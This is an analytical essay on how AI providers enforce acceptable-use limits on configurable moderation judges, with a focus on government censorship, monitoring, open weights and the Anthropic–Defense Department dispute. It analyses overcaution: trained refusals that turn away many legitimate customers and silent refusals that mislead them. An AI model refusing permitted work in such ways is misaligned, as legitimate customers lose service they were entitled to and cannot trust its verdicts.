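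Chakrabarti and colleagues released their first CoPE judge under an OpenRAIL licence. OpenRAIL licences let anyone use and adapt a model but forbid certain uses, and anyone who passes the model on must include the same restrictions. The forbidden uses differ between licences, so whether a censor using the judge would be in breach depends on the specific licence.

| Terms | Government censorship | Closest other limit |
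|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy | Forbidden by name | No tracking of people's communications without consent |
| OpenAI's usage policies | Not mentioned | No interference with human rights; approval needed for security and police uses |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss policy | Not mentioned | Obey applicable law |
| Google's generative AI policy | Not mentioned | No monitoring of people without consent |
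| Meta's Llama 4 policy | Not mentioned | No collecting of private information without a legal right |
| OpenRAIL licences | Depends on the licence's list | Depends on the licence's list |

Limits on open-weight models have been getting weaker. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* bound everyone who used earlier Gemma models to a list of prohibited uses. In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 instead. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents this as a benefit to developers, who no longer need to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Meta released Muse Glimmer in August, also under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). These general-purpose models can also work as judges. In the Bluesky study, Gemma 4 caught as many violations as Google's hosted model, though it flagged more innocent posts. ROOST describes CoPE-B-A4B, one of Zentropi's newer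 judges, as open source, and the usual definition of that term rules out any restriction on what people use the software for.

Even Anthropic's clause leaves many cases unclear, because it applies only to censorship "on behalf of" a government. Many states, including China, hold platforms responsible for what users write and leave much of the deleting to them. Anthropic's policy expressly permits content moderation as long as the customer isn't using it for a forbidden purpose, so Anthropic would have to decide whether a platform that deletes posts for fear of punishment is moderating or censoring. The clause could also prohibit work that many people would want to continue. For example, a police unit that searches for terrorist recruitment videos and asks platforms to remove them is identifying content for a government to suppress.

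These terms protect employees somewhat more. When a customer uses Claude to evaluate a worker's behaviour, Anthropic requires the customer to tell the worker that AI was involved and to have the recommendation reviewed by a qualified person with authority to change it. OpenAI and Google forbid certain automated employment decisions without human review. But an employer could meet a review requirement by having a manager approve each flag, which would do little to protect a union organiser if the manager also wanted to get rid of them.

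Anthropic also exempts customers who have the model apply a fixed rule without exercising judgment about the individual. This resembles the distinction Judge Lin drew in the Workday case. Under this exemption, an employer with a precise enough policy might not have to review the verdicts at all.

### Four ways to enforce a limit

A provider can put a limit in a contract, monitor accounts and ban offenders, train the model to refuse, or control who gets access. Each method requires different information to be available to the provider or the model.

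A provider can enforce a contract only if it knows who the customer is and can show what the customer did. Anthropic's terms for US government buyers bind the agency and its staff to the usage policy, so Anthropic knows whom to hold responsible. With open weights, the provider may not know who is using the model. Google says that by April 2026 people had downloaded its Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Meta takes reports of Llama policy violations by email, and OpenAI has a web form for reporting content generated with its open models. But someone whose post has disappeared rarely knows which model judged it, so most reports will have to come from researchers and the customer's own staff.

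Account monitoring requires the provider to see what customers send and what the model returns, usually over many requests, because a single request often looks ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating a text or changing some code, that could be innocent or part of an abuse depending on the context. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour. Google uses both automated systems and human review, according to a help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

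Monitoring should be easier with a hosted judge than with a chatbot, because the customer has to send its policy with the content. A ministry's rule against jokes about the president would appear in every request. However, the provider would then be reading its customers' rules and their users' posts, including private messages from people who have never heard of the provider. This intrusion would be especially serious on a domestic violence forum. The provider could reduce it by checking policies first and reading posts only when a policy raised suspicion, but a customer with something to hide would not state its aims so plainly in its policy.

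Trained refusals need no monitoring. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that many developers described reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a way to stop models from producing what their policies forbid. The risks Meta listed for this training in Llama 2 closely matched the uses its licence banned. A refusal works wherever the model runs, but the model has to recognise the forbidden purpose from the text it is given. The instructions on the server linked to Baidu told a model to sort articles into 38 topics. Apart from the job title they gave the model, they might have been written for a newspaper archive.

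A provider can check customers' location and identity without seeing their content, but customers can easily misstate both. OpenAI does not allow access from China, yet its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users there who connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location. Zentropi checks identity for one of its judges, *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, which assesses images and video as well as text. Customers must buy a commercial licence, give contact details and state the intended use. A censor could lie on the form, but Zentropi could at least cite the false statement. Resellers can also hide who the customers are, since a provider may see only the reseller's account. Since November, OpenAI has required companies to get approval before giving others direct access to its models.

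How much of this remains depends on where the model runs.

| Way to enforce a limit | Hosted service | Customer's private cloud | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Named customer; the provider may have records of use | Named customer, but the customer holds the records | Often no named customer and no records |
| Monitoring and bans | Possible | Only if the contract gives the provider access | Not possible |
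| Trained refusals | Present, and the provider can update them | Present, though updates depend on the customer | Present at release, but the customer can alter the model |
| Regional and identity checks | At sign-up and during use | When the parties sign | At the download, if at all |

The private-cloud column describes a model that the provider licenses to run on machines the customer controls. The last column applies when a customer runs gpt-oss-safeguard in its own cloud.

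### Whom OpenAI has banned

OpenAI has published more than most providers about the state-linked users it removes. Between February 2024 and October 2025, it disrupted and reported over 40 networks that broke its policies. Only some had links to governments, and the others included scammers and criminal hackers.

Several of the banned users wanted help with surveillance. In the October 2025 report, OpenAI describes one who asked ChatGPT for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe". The tool would supposedly scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, on behalf of a government client. Another user, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records to flag travel by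 people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk, a category the proposal did not define. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not verify whether any Chinese government body had used either tool.

The "probe" is the closest thing in these reports to a configurable judge used for censorship. Someone would have had to write down what counted as extremist or political, and a model or filter would have had to apply that definition to posts. OpenAI had no rule on censorship and banned the account under its rules on national security uses.

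In June 2026 OpenAI reported banning two further groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One was probably part of a social media team at a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. The other used vocabulary typical of the public security system and asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse them in bulk and send warnings. It produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it. OpenAI could not determine which institution the second group belonged to.

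The most detailed case is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators found posts online that matched the report, including a rare hashtag, but hardly anyone had seen them, and one set of YouTube videos had views in single figures.

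The refusal worked, but the campaign went ahead anyway. It's hard to tell how much the refusal hindered the operators. It may have delayed them by a few hours, or left them with worse posts than ChatGPT would have written. Judging from its own cases, OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts usually mattered more to whether a post spread than AI-written content did.

The same user's reports referred to systematic use of AI to monitor and profile people, mostly with open-weight models run on local machines. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, the operators were doing the sensitive work on models that no provider could watch, and OpenAI found out about it only because they also used ChatGPT to edit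 their writing.

These operators also tried to silence people without running an AI judge of their own. According to the user, they provoked Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government, into arguing on X and then filed thousands of reports against his replies, hoping that X's automated systems would restrict his account. OpenAI could not confirm that they had sent the reports, but the account was restricted in late November 2025. On another occasion they reportedly forged documents from a US county court to get a platform to remove content, but did not complete the attempt. An acceptable-use policy cannot stop people from exploiting somebody else's moderation from outside. The platform has to deal with them, for instance by not letting the number of complaints influence the verdict.

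The evidence that limits hold is mixed. OpenAI found these users and removed them, which exposed activity that might otherwise have stayed secret. But the users had more or less identified themselves by pasting in work reports and describing their clients. A customer who sent only a policy and a stream of posts would have given investigators much less information. The reports also cover only the people OpenAI caught, so readers can't calculate from them what share it missed. And OpenAI has a stake in what it reports, particularly in June, when one of the networks it described was spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data.

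None of these bans shows OpenAI stopping a government that was already using its models to censor posts at scale. Either few governments use hosted American models that way, which would make sense because they can download other models for free, or nobody has noticed the ones that do.

### The cost to everyone else

A provider that forbids certain policies is again deciding which rules its customers may write, which configurable judges were supposed to make unnecessary. This matters least when the limits are in a contract, because an honest customer can read them before signing and the judge still applies every rule it receives. It matters more when the provider trains the judge to refuse certain rules, because the provider is then deliberately making the judge less steerable.

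Censors and ordinary customers can give the model the same policy, which makes acceptable-use limits hard to enforce. "Flag any post that criticises the president" might come from a ministry, a chess forum that bans politics, a campaign team that wants to know what voters dislike, or researchers studying what a ministry deletes.

Suppose that 10,000 customers use a judge and 20 of them are political censors. If the judge recognises 90 per cent of the censors' policies and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the others, it will turn away 18 censors and about 100 legitimate customers. Turning away the 100 might be justified if the 18 censors had nowhere else to go, but it brings very little benefit if they can switch to a Chinese model the same day.

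The judge can refuse to apply a policy openly, by returning an error, or silently, by passing every post. A provider that wants its customers to trust the judge's other verdicts has to make it refuse openly. Silent refusal might lead the ministry to believe that nobody was criticising the president, but it would also mislead the chess forum, which would probably spend weeks rewriting a rule that had nothing wrong with it.

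There may also be side effects on neighbouring subjects. Safety training seems to have made Llama Guard 4 worse at applying Bluesky's rules, and a judge trained never to flag criticism of a government might start missing threats against officials. Chakrabarti and colleagues' method of training on contradictory policies might help. A developer could keep a few labels the same under every policy and vary the rest, so that the model learned the limits of those exceptions, though someone would still have to test whether it had.

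### What a narrow floor could contain

A floor is a limit that no customer's policy may override. It can stop a judge from clearing content such as sexual images of children, or from condemning content such as criticism of a government. The first kind is much easier to build because the relevant information is in the content the judge receives.

Child sexual abuse is the obvious candidate for a floor. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all forbid customers to use their models for it, and a judge that always flagged images of it wouldn't restrict any lawful platform. Even this floor would have to be narrow, because a judge that flagged what members of a survivors' forum wrote about their own abuse would harm the people the floor was supposed to protect. Intimate images made or shared without the subject's consent are another candidate, as the Grok case shows, but a judge usually can't tell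 from the picture whether the person in it consented.

All four companies forbid support for terrorism, but governments regularly call their opponents terrorists, so a judge with a built-in rule against terrorist content would also need a built-in definition of who counts as a terrorist. A useful test for any proposed floor is whether people with opposed politics would mostly agree about which posts fall under it, as they would for child abuse images but not for "extremism".

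OpenAI has proposed something much broader. In its October 2025 report, it wrote that "democratic AI" includes preventing authoritarian regimes from using AI to amass power, control their citizens, or threaten other states. This is a sensible aim, but the wording covers only authoritarian regimes, and elected governments have also misused filters. OpenAI also describes the underlying principles as ones America has always stood for, so a customer in India or Brazil could fairly ask why an American company's idea of democracy should govern its moderation.

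Providers could answer that question better by basing their floor on Article 19 of the Covenant. It would then at least come from a treaty that most states have joined, not from a company's own preferences. A judge can't apply the Article 19 test with only a policy and a post to go on, but people at the provider could apply it to a particular customer, with time to ask for an explanation and hear an appeal. OpenAI already lets users appeal when they think it has enforced its policies wrongly.

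This suggests dividing enforcement between the model and the provider according to the information each has. Providers can train limits on content into the model, but limits on who is using the judge, and for what, belong more naturally in contracts and account reviews, even though they then won't cover open-weight judges. Training this second kind of limit into the model would obstruct many harmless customers, such as chess forums, and probably stop few government ministries.

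### Permissions in layers

Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, has a different design, with permissions in layers. Anthropic sets the outer limits, companies that build products on Claude ("operators") can adjust Claude's behaviour within those limits, and users can adjust it further within what the operator allows. An operator can confine Claude to questions about cooking, or give it a new name and personality, but may not turn it against the users it is talking to. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and refuse to help the operator act illegally against users, for example by collecting their data unlawfully.

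This approach is attractive for configurable judges because it protects people without deciding what every product should allow. The operator keeps nearly all its choices and loses only the ability to use the tool against the people it affects.

It transfers badly, though, because the person judged is not a user in this sense. When a platform has Claude assess a post, the platform gives the instructions and the post is the material to examine. The post's author isn't talking to Claude and can't receive an answer from it. A chatbot that works against its users has usually gone wrong, but a judge is meant to reach conclusions that some people won't like, and nobody would want a floor that prevented it from ever acting against a scammer's interests.

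A version for judges would have to protect fair treatment instead. The judge could always name the clause it relied on and report when the policy doesn't settle a case. It could also refuse any policy that penalizes people for who they are, such as "remove every post by a Roma user", because that purpose is visible in the text. These limits would barely restrict legitimate customers. But the judge can't ensure that a post's author sees the clause, so the duty to pass it on would have to come from a contract or a law such as the Digital Services Act.

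### A customer more powerful than the provider

Unlike small customers, governments can often negotiate a provider's terms, and most providers leave room for this. Anthropic's policy allows contracts that tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to specific partners, and Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies to get in touch if the Llama policy prohibits what they want to do.

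There are decent reasons to grant some customers exceptions to the acceptable-use policy, since an agency that rescues trafficked children may need to do things that nobody else should. But the people whose messages an agency screens can read only the public policy, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't promise in their public policies to publish the exceptions.

In the United States, friction over such limits began with law enforcement. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, drawing on reporting by Semafor, describes how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement ran into Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance, censorship and criminal justice. The agencies complained about the same list that contains the clause on censoring for a government.

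A larger dispute followed in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued. In March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the matter. Both rulings were interim and concerned the government's treatment of Anthropic, so they did not decide what limits a provider may impose on a military.

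One argument for the department's position is that elected officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters and courts for how they use the armed forces. A supplier that could veto lawful operations would hold a kind of public power that nobody gave it. Matthew Prince had a similar worry when Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer. But a supplier is normally free to decide what it sells. Requiring only that surveillance be lawful is also a weak limit, because technology often advances faster than legislation. A government could lawfully buy a great deal of data about its citizens and have a model read all of it, which no agency ever had the staff to do.

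For configurable judges, the dispute shows that a contractual limit can survive pressure from a very powerful customer if the provider will accept the consequences. Anthropic could refuse because it was a large company with many other customers. A start-up with one government contract would probably have given in, and nobody outside would have known. The dispute also shows that one provider's refusal may achieve little when a competitor is ready to sign, as with Websense in Yemen. OpenAI's agreement still had limits, however. Its current policies prohibit using its tools for mass domestic surveillance, even by national security partners, so the two companies' public limits on that subject now look fairly similar.

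Anthropic's published policy still forbids tracking people without their consent and operating weapons. It also still contains the sentence about tailored government contracts, so readers can't tell from it what any particular agency has agreed to.

### What open release gives up and gains

If Anthropic had released Claude's weights, this dispute would not have arisen, because the department would have downloaded the model and used it as it liked. A provider that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban customers or withdraw the model, and its contract terms become little more than requests. The released copy still has its refusals, but a customer who controls the model can remove them.

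In return, the people being judged get some privacy from the provider. Google promotes Gemma 4 for private, local use, and Hugging Face recommends Meta's Muse Glimmer for the same purpose. This privacy matters for a helpline that screens messages from people in danger, because every company that receives a message might leak it or have to hand it to the police. To enforce limits on a hosted service, someone has to look at what customers are doing, so the same design cannot offer both full privacy from the provider and full protection from bad customers.

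Outsiders can also examine open models more closely than hosted ones. Anyone with access can test a hosted judge's verdicts, but the provider may change the model before another team repeats the test. With open weights, researchers can keep the exact version a platform used and rerun a disputed decision years later. They can also compare a safety model with the model it came from, as the Bluesky researchers did with Llama Guard 4.

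The third gain is independence from the provider's commercial decisions and from its government. Perspective's customers are losing their tool because Jigsaw has decided to stop running it. Google says Gemma already helps automate state licensing in Ukraine and supports a project covering India's 22 official languages. A foreign government would take a risk by building such systems on a service that an American company could cut off. The Defense Department dispute gave foreign governments another reason to worry, because it showed how hard Washington is willing to press an AI company over the terms on which it supplies its models.

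Whether these gains outweigh the losses depends on the judge. Releasing another English text judge changes little for a censor who already has Qwen and Gemma, but it offers thousands of small platforms useful privacy and independence. The balance could differ for a judge that was much better than anything else at reading Uyghur or Tibetan, languages in which the Chinese government has had to pay for better models. It would help Uyghur and Tibetan speakers abroad moderate their own forums, but it would also help the police read those forums. A developer with such a model could host it and check who its customers are, at least until comparable models were available elsewhere. Exiled communities would then have to send their messages through a company's servers, and some would reasonably refuse.
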